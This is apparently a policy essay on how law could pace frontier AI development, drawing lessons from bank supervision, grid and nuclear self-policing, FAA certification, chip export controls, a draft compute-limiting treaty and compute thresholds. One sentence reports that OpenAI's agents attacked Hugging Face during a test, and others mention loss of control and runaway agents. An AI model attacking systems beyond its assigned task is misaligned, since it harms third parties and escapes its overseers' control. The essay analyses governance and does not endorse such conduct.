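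Michael Barr, who led the review, partly blamed looser rules and a change in policy after 2018. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to avoid burdening banks unnecessarily and to gather more evidence before acting. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the Federal Reserve's inspector general put more of the blame on the supervisors. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the supervisors had been assertive enough, but about procedures rather than the risks that ruined the bank.

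The Federal Reserve's list of the 31 findings partly supports that witness. Only seven directly concerned withdrawals or interest rates, while many of the others dealt with matters such as computer access and data protection. But seven warnings about the right risks should have been enough if somebody had set and enforced deadlines. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published new principles instructing examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. The principles may improve what examiners look for but do not ensure that they will act sooner.

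### Electricity standards gain legal force

North American power companies set up a joint reliability council, now called NERC, in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Its experts wrote standards for tasks such as training controllers and keeping trees away from power lines. Compliance was voluntary, and companies relied on one another's good sense because a failure on one network could spread to the rest.

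On August 14, 2003, an alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio company that also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, so its controllers did not realise they were losing power lines, three of which had sagged into overgrown trees. The failures spread within hours, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint American and Canadian investigation concluded that FirstEnergy had broken several standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), but NERC could not fine it.

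NERC had been asking Congress for legal backing since the late 1990s, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided it. NERC still drafts the standards with industry experts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve a draft, send it back, or order NERC to address a neglected subject. The standards became compulsory in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Florida Power & Light later paid $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

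AI developers could use a similar arrangement, in which technical experts write standards and a public body makes them binding. But the public body's legal power helps only where a standard exists. After cold weather disabled power plants in Texas in 2011, NERC issued voluntary advice on preparing for winter. A winter storm in February 2021 disrupted more than 1,000 generating units and left millions of Texans without power, and over 200 people died. NERC's first compulsory standards for cold weather took effect in 2023.

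### Why did self-policing work in nuclear power?

The usual explanation for why nuclear plant owners police one another is that they share a reputation. After Three Mile Island, they saw that the public would judge all of them by the worst one. *Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), takes its title from this idea.

A common interest was not enough by itself, though. In 1975 Congress made every reactor owner liable to contribute after another owner's accident, yet the companies formed no effective body to police themselves until an accident happened. Some electricity companies neglected the trees near their lines, even though their failures could black out other companies' customers. Newcomers to nuclear power may feel the shared risk less strongly. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government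 programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers, although others said they might.

Shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the company that had designed the reactor, embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

The threat of a regulator stepping in seems to have mattered more. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. INPO then helped force out two of the owner's top executives by passing damaging information to the NRC. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", but companies accept them partly because the alternative is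 stricter government control. According to a presentation on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had strong powers but did not use them in time, so a regulator in reserve helps only if it is willing to act early enough. AI developers do not yet face even the threat of a regulator stepping in for most of what they do. President Trump said that the companies behind the White House accord "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The six companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, but the promise is voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

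Cooperation between nuclear operators depends less on a lack of competition than some suggest. Power companies traditionally had their own territories, so they lost no customers by helping each other, but about half of American reactors later passed to companies that sell power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at those plants and improved on some measures. INPO says its members kept sharing safety information after they began to compete, although they keep data about power markets to themselves.

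NERC had the opposite experience. It told Congress that companies which used to cooperate over the grid had become competitors with less reason to follow voluntary rules. Cooperation may have been easier in nuclear power because an operator loses no sales by telling others how it maintains a pump, and a well-run plant produces more electricity. On the grid, a company pays the whole cost of its spare capacity or tree cutting, while its neighbours share the benefit.

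AI developers resemble nuclear operators when they exchange warnings about security flaws, which help everyone and reveal little. When they consider delaying a model, they are more like the power companies on the grid, because a company that delays loses sales while its competitors get much of the benefit. Self-policing is therefore more likely to work for some common rules than for pacing development.

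*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance, preferably through a mutual insurer, could push AI developers into an arrangement like INPO's before a disaster. The insurer would inspect its members and charge careless ones more. The paper estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, so the inspections might be worth more than the payouts. It also says the Frontier Model Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

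### An aviation agency for AI

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes regulating frontier models the way the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

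Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to report critical incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the models and publish a review.

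Anthropic offers several ways to enforce this and does not insist on any one of them. The table compares FAA certification with review by a government agency, the option Anthropic describes most fully.

| | FAA certification | Agency review in Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | No passenger flights without approval | Release allowed unless the agency intervenes |
| **Who checks** | FAA staff and authorised employees of the manufacturer | The developer, then an independent evaluator |
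| **Test** | Detailed rules, some with numerical targets | Whether a significant risk of catastrophic harm remains |
| **Later changes** | Approval for significant design changes | New published tests for a riskier model, and regular risk reports |
| **Sanctions** | Refusing a certificate or grounding the fleet | Fines, a ban on further releases, and limits on existing models in extreme cases |

This option is weaker than aircraft certification because a developer would not have to wait for permission, but it does address one of the problems behind the MAX crashes. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer, and the agency could rate them and assign the best ones at random, so the developer could not choose a lenient one.

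Anthropic also suggests that the agency should not act on its own assessment of risk, but only after particular violations, such as a missing report, or after the developer or the evaluator has found a significant danger. This would make political abuse harder, but if officials noticed a danger that the evaluator had missed, they could do nothing. The FAA's analysts were similarly placed to notice a danger after the first MAX crash, and the public needed the agency to act on what they found. A better compromise might let the agency suspend a model briefly on its own judgement, and then require the agency to convince a court.

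Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken that accusation because they would exempt small companies, but a growing competitor would face the full cost once it crossed them.

A more basic difficulty is that methods for testing AI systems still have to be worked out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal from the same month for giving far too little detail on measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies. Anthropic's plan has much the same gap, although the company admits that evaluation is a young discipline and wants public or pooled money to develop it.

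### Where AI differs from aircraft

Regulators have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what AI evaluations should measure than about airworthiness standards. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but a model has no comparable parts, and nobody can list everything users will ask it to do. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that regulators cannot apply aviation's requirements to whole AI systems but could apply them to the documents that specify how a system should behave.

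AI products also change much faster than aircraft. The 737 MAX is a version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model within months and alter its safeguards in a day. A regulator could continuously examine the developer's procedures as well as each model, which is roughly how bank supervision works. But examiners can focus too much on procedures and neglect the largest risks, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank.

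When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, airlines parked fewer than 400 aircraft, and anyone could see whether they had complied. An agency could order a company to switch off an AI model on its own servers, but it could not switch off copies that other people already hold. Checks before release and security against theft therefore matter more for AI than for aircraft.

A model can also do harm before its developer releases it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The FAA controls test flights too, but the NRC is probably a better example here, because a company needs its approval before building a reactor and again before running one. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to report on the risks of models they use internally, but its proposed sanctions mostly concern deployment. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful models might come to resemble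 nuclear materials more than aircraft, and by November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as deployment.

Supporters of regulation can reply that regulators of aviation, nuclear power and banking also began without settled measures. American officials started certifying aircraft in 1927, decades before anyone set the one-in-a-billion target. The NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, when commercial reactors had been running for almost 30 years. Federal examiners had inspected banks for more than a century before their agencies set numerical minimums for capital in 1981. In each case regulators began with judgement and simple requirements, then improved them by inspecting operators and investigating what went wrong.

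An AI agency could start before perfect tests exist by checking what it already can, such as whether a developer protects its weights, runs the tests it promised and reports incidents. But the older industries learned a great deal from accidents they could recover from. AI regulators can learn in the same way from break-ins and malfunctions, but not from a disaster that leaves no chance to try again.

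## Can law reach developers in rival countries?

An American agency with the power to block unsafe models could not send inspectors to DeepSeek's offices in Hangzhou or fine Moonshot AI in Beijing. A government can influence developers abroad in two main ways. It can restrict something they need, such as advanced chips, whether or not their own government agrees. It can also make an agreement with their government, which then has to enforce the rules at home.

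### Control over chips

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022. Most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan, but American export law reaches them through the foreign direct product rule. A factory that makes a listed chip with American software or equipment needs a US licence to sell it to a restricted customer. If it ignored the rule, it could lose the American technology it depends on.

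Such controls work best when there are few suppliers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them.

US officials have both loosened and tightened the controls in 2026. In January they stopped presuming they would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to decide case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American customers and independent testing in the United States. In May, guidance from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, confirmed that exporters need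 a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. A developer in Beijing, for example, could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing any chips. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop companies getting round the controls this way. The US Commerce Department has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export, so the rule restricts the chips in the data centre instead of the rental.

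According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since November 19 a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance, or about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score 15,824 each. Running at half their top speed, 758 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than eight years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore leaves room for ordinary business use but very little for frontier training.

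The rule counts data centres that are linked to work together as a single data centre, so an operator can't escape it by dividing the chips among several buildings. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The rule depends heavily on suppliers and data centres finding out who their customers really are, and a Chinese developer could try to hide behind a company registered elsewhere.

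### Have the controls worked?

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. The November rule on remote access is too recent for its effects to be known.

Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting that access. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, after four years of restrictions. The gap might have closed without the restrictions, but nobody can test that.

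Smuggling also weakens the controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. China could also stop needing American chips, and the United States loses some of its influence as Chinese chipmakers improve. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

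Even successful chip controls only slow Chinese developers down. They do not require those developers to test a model or secure its weights, and a company short of chips may be tempted to use fewer of them for safety tests.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Chip controls have even less effect on a model whose weights are already public. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. People can copy it without sending anything through customs.

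American export law generally does not cover published software. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a control on the weights of advanced closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. The control could not have stopped Chinese companies from publishing their own models even if it had been kept.

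Governments can still limit large-scale use of published weights, because running millions of copies of a model or training it much further takes many chips. But 16 H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold that trillion-parameter model. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford.

### What governments have agreed so far

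Governments have set up several international bodies and agreements on AI, but none of them can make a frontier developer slow down.

| | Who takes part | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it, including non-European ones | Protection of human rights, through each country's own law |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Nothing; it publishes assessments |
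| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Nothing; it is a forum |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China | Nothing; members test models together |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that accept China's proposal | No compulsory powers in the 2025 proposal |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Nothing; either side can send a warning |

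The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these that creates binding duties. It binds a country only once that country and enough others have ratified it. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI, but it mostly leaves out research and development. Countries do not have to apply it to national security activities, and they can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It would therefore largely not cover a developer that trains a dangerous model for internal use. China has not signed. The United States signed under President Biden, but a signature alone does not oblige it to carry out the convention.

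The UN's work includes China but is not binding. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel might help governments agree on the facts, much as the UN's climate panel does.

The safety institutes' network has practical expertise that a treaty would need, because governments can hardly enforce a common limit if their testers get different results from the same model. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang presented it mainly as a way to share AI's benefits and bring countries' rules closer together.

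The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a UN General Assembly process on verifying what frontier developers do, and eventually a body with wide legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems. The General Assembly generally cannot bind states. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto there.

The incident channel is the only instrument on the list designed for the two leading AI powers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026. The proposal left out chip controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House did say the two sides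 would establish the channel and hold another high-level exchange by November (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

Bessent said on November 10 that the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing the AI incident channel two days later.

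Such a channel could be valuable if runaway agents from one country attacked the other, because officials might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. But it only helps if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A stronger model is the convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted after Chernobyl, which requires a country that has an accident to notify any other country the accident could affect.

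### How China governs its own developers

An agreement with China could work only if Chinese law then bound DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers. China has no comprehensive AI law, but it regulates public AI services more directly than the United States does. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. In practice, the company needs their acceptance before launching a public chatbot.

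The rules focus on the content that models produce. Models must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical document for these assessments tells companies to sample at least 1,000 test questions and obtain acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Other rules cover personal data, discrimination and labels on AI-generated material.

Chinese officials have begun to deal with frontier risks too. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks, and a government-backed safety framework discusses loss of human control, though companies do not have to follow it. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

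The Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a Chinese developer can train a much more capable model and use it internally without going through this process. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. The Chinese government could probably close its own gap faster than a Western legislature could, but a foreign government would want proof that Chinese officials enforced the new rule against state projects as well as private companies.

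### What would inspectors have to check?

A treaty limiting the pace of AI development would need a way for each government to check whether the other was cheating. Inspectors could start with the hardware, which is easier to find than research.

| What they check | Feasible now | Still difficult |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Watching a few factories and tracking their sales | China's growing separate supply chain |
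| Existing chips | Sales records, and searches for large sites | Clusters of fewer than about 1,000 chips |
| Data centres | Location, size and power use | What the chips inside are computing |
| Training runs | Inspectors on site, logs and repeated calculations | Secure monitoring from a distance |
| Research | Interviews and whistleblowers | Small teams with a new method |

Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s. The largest sites need so much electricity and cooling that companies can hardly hide them. Sites with fewer than 100 chips could be very hard to find.

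Anthropic seems more pessimistic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's view that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The two views are compatible, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre without showing whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

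Inspectors inside the building have several ways to check whether chips are being used for large-scale training. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does, so slow cables between them can make large-scale training impractical. Operators can also declare each job and keep records, and inspectors can then repeat part of the calculation to check the result. In the longer term, chips could report what they are doing. Scher and colleagues think that chips that can do this securely enough for rival states are probably two to five years away.

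Better algorithms are a harder problem because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. The same paper used an estimate that this requirement falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) later estimated the gain at about sixfold a year, which would shorten this to about two and a half years. A treaty that limited only computing would therefore have to keep lowering its limits, until inspectors were looking for machines that ordinary businesses own.

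### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty to prevent this. The treaty goes well beyond pacing and would stop progress at the frontier, possibly for decades.

Under the draft, countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than developers used for some leading models in 2025. People could keep using older models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries would also restrict research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

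Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these groups and move them where necessary, though companies could still own the chips. The limit is set at 16 H100s because that many could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries could request inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

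The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, which is a serious weakness because China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft, is stricter, because its executive council can stop a requested inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own satellites and spies, and by offering whistleblowers asylum.

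Enforcement would begin with sanctions and could end with sabotage or military strikes on data centres, even in countries that had never joined the treaty. The authors argue that stating this threat openly would make it a better deterrent. But a treaty does not normally bind a country that rejects it, and the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers would not accept that training a model is an armed attack. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

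A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built weapons despite sanctions, so this condition is meant to make it harder for a departing country to race ahead.

Part of the draft already looks out of date. It concentrates on training because its authors thought the models of August 2025 could do little to help create superintelligence. They warned that governments would need more intrusive checks on how people used models once those models could automate much of AI research. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation. A treaty negotiated now would probably need those checks from the start.

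The paper accepts that governments are not ready to sign. It suggests starting with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then moving to advance notice of large training runs, and only later to verified limits. The incident channel would be an early step.

### With China or without it?

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He supports a joint slowdown by companies in democratic countries, continued chip controls and whatever cooperation with China is possible. He welcomed the incident channel. His plan depends on the American lead being long enough to give time for the safety work. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing and that export controls protect it.

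If American developers slow down alone, the delay they can achieve before Chinese developers catch up is limited to the length of their lead. Suppose that lead is nine months and Chinese developers keep up their present pace. If the Americans stop, they lose their lead in nine months. If they go at half speed, they lose it in 18 months, but they will have made nine months' progress in that time, so the delay is still nine months. If chip controls also halved the Chinese pace, both sides could continue at half speed and the lead would not shrink. American restraint might also slow Chinese developers directly, since they learn from American models.

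Lifland disagrees that a year or two would be enough, because he expects learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence to take far longer than any American lead. He wants an early pause, partly to signal to China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China were determined to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. His plan depends on alignment being that difficult, and its best outcome also requires China to be willing to make a deal.

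Others fear that any slowdown would give China the lead. Vice President JD Vance raised this worry in a May 2025 New York Times interview, asking what would happen if America paused and China did not. This view assumes that China would carry on and that getting ahead would bring it a large and lasting advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but questions how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

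China's willingness to accept limits may depend on what it gets in return. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that it will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling, presumably through tighter restrictions, to encourage a deal that limits both countries. This approach makes chip controls a bargaining tool, whereas Amodei would keep them even while seeking cooperation. China seems to have little reason to accept limits on its training runs if the United States could keep restricting its access to chips as before.

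Nobody can yet measure how long alignment will take, but the two governments could find out more about each other's intentions without giving up much. Each could notify the other before its companies' largest training runs and let inspectors visit one data centre. If China refused, that would strengthen the case for relying on export controls. If it accepted, both countries would learn whether the inspections worked before relying on them for anything important.

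## Can legal institutions act fast enough?

Governments could take years to negotiate a treaty, and even a domestic rule may arrive after developers have replaced the models it was meant for. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called this lag between law and technology the "pacing problem" in a 2011 book. He argued that it arises because legislatures write rules around the technology of the day and the institutions that could update those rules have become slower. In 1986, for example, Congress let police obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because hardly anyone then left messages on a server that long. Congress left the provision in place long after people began storing years of email online.

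Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI also makes it harder for regulators to understand what they are regulating. They can buy a car and crash-test it, but most of what is known about frontier models stays inside the companies that build them.

### How long the law takes

| Legal step | Starting point | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months, plus 12 before fines |
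| California's SB 53 | Transparency duties proposed, July 2025 | January 2026 | Under 6 months |
| Significant federal rule | Agency starts work | Final rule | About 48 months on average |
| *United States v. Google*, on internet search | Complaint, October 2020 | Ruling on remedies, September 2025 | 58 months, before appeals |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | No published proposal | June 2026 | Immediate |

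The figure for federal rules comes from Congress's audit office, which examined 16 of them in 2009. The quickest took about a year and the slowest nearly 14 years.

SB 53 looks fast partly because the count starts on July 9, 2025, when *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the new duties. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced an earlier AI safety bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed. Counting from then, California took almost 23 months. The EU looks slower than it was, because its original proposal contained little about general-purpose models. Legislators added most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, 32 months before the duties began.

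AI developers move faster than most of these procedures. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated in November 2026, it makes what used to be 24 months of progress in the 12 months it takes to pass a law. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. At 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, 12 months would bring as much progress as 13 to 35 months did before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, so the trend does not rest on Anthropic's data alone.

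However, old laws written in general terms can apply to new technology immediately. Six days after Amodei's essay on pacing appeared, subscribers sued four AI companies under the Sherman Act of 1890, though they may wait years for a judgment. The Commerce Department could act immediately in June because Congress had given it the power in 2018. Much more of the delay in the table comes from creating a power than from using it. That is a reason to pass a law before an emergency, but legislators then have to guess which models it should cover.

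### How a compute threshold goes out of date

In SB 53, California's legislators used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to guess which AI models would be most dangerous. The threshold works only if training compute tracks capability, so that the most dangerous models are also the ones trained with the most compute.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that the link between training compute and capability is weak. The paper, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), includes the company's data on pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting both pretraining and later stages, and that some of these models set new performance records.

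This can happen because methods improve. Suppose a model needs exactly 10²⁶ operations in the year a law passes, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, as one 2025 estimate suggests. A developer could match that model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10²⁵ would keep equivalent models covered for about 15 months longer, or about 25 months if efficiency improved only threefold a year.

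It is hard to measure how quickly training is becoming more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. But their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and the study left out companies' secret methods and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

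Reinforcement learning can add a great deal to a model's capabilities. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own alignment risks.

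A company that has trained even one model above SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains a frontier developer, so the law still applies to it when a newer model falls below the threshold. But according to National Law Review, many of the law's duties, such as the transparency report due at release, apply only to models that are themselves above the threshold. If Anthropic releases a better model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the law does not require that report, even if an older and weaker model needed one. SB 53 does not apply at all to a rival that reaches the frontier without ever crossing the threshold.

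It is unclear how many models escape in this way, because even well-informed outsiders cannot easily tell which models the law covers. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ and had to revise the estimate down. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed 10²⁶.

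A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that chips get cheaper, so each year more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations. David Sacks made a similar complaint in October about Anthropic's draft federal bill, which had a threshold of 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks and Kaplan can both be right, because over time a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models while missing some of the most capable ones.

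### Other places to draw the line

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, California has to consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are good criteria for comparing the alternatives.

| Threshold | Example | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? | Main weakness |
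|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 | Usually | Only with the developer's records | Misses efficient models |
| Capability | Help with biological weapons | No | Only with access and good tests | Tests go out of date |
| Spending | $100 million a year, plus $5 million on one model | Usually | Yes, with audited accounts | Training the same model gets cheaper |
| Developer's size | $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | Yes, with audited accounts | Misses rich companies with nothing to sell |

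The spending figures come from a Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A revenue test would not cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without having a product.

Capability is closest to what legislators care about, but is the hardest to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Experts can also disagree about a threshold that a company wrote for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning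 threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later.

Anthropic's draft bill combines the compute threshold with a test of harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that officials could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Combining two tests is sensible in outline, but spending would be a better first test than compute. A regulator could use companies' accounts to decide whom to watch, and capability tests to decide what to do about each model.

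### Who would run the tests?

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best equipped public body for this work. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, but it depends on developers to give it access. The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger legal powers, including the right to demand a model's source code, but its evaluation unit started enforcement with only 36 people. In 2025 it sought about €9 million of outside technical help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has little money or power. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic alone has since committed more than 50,000 times as much to computing and infrastructure over several years.

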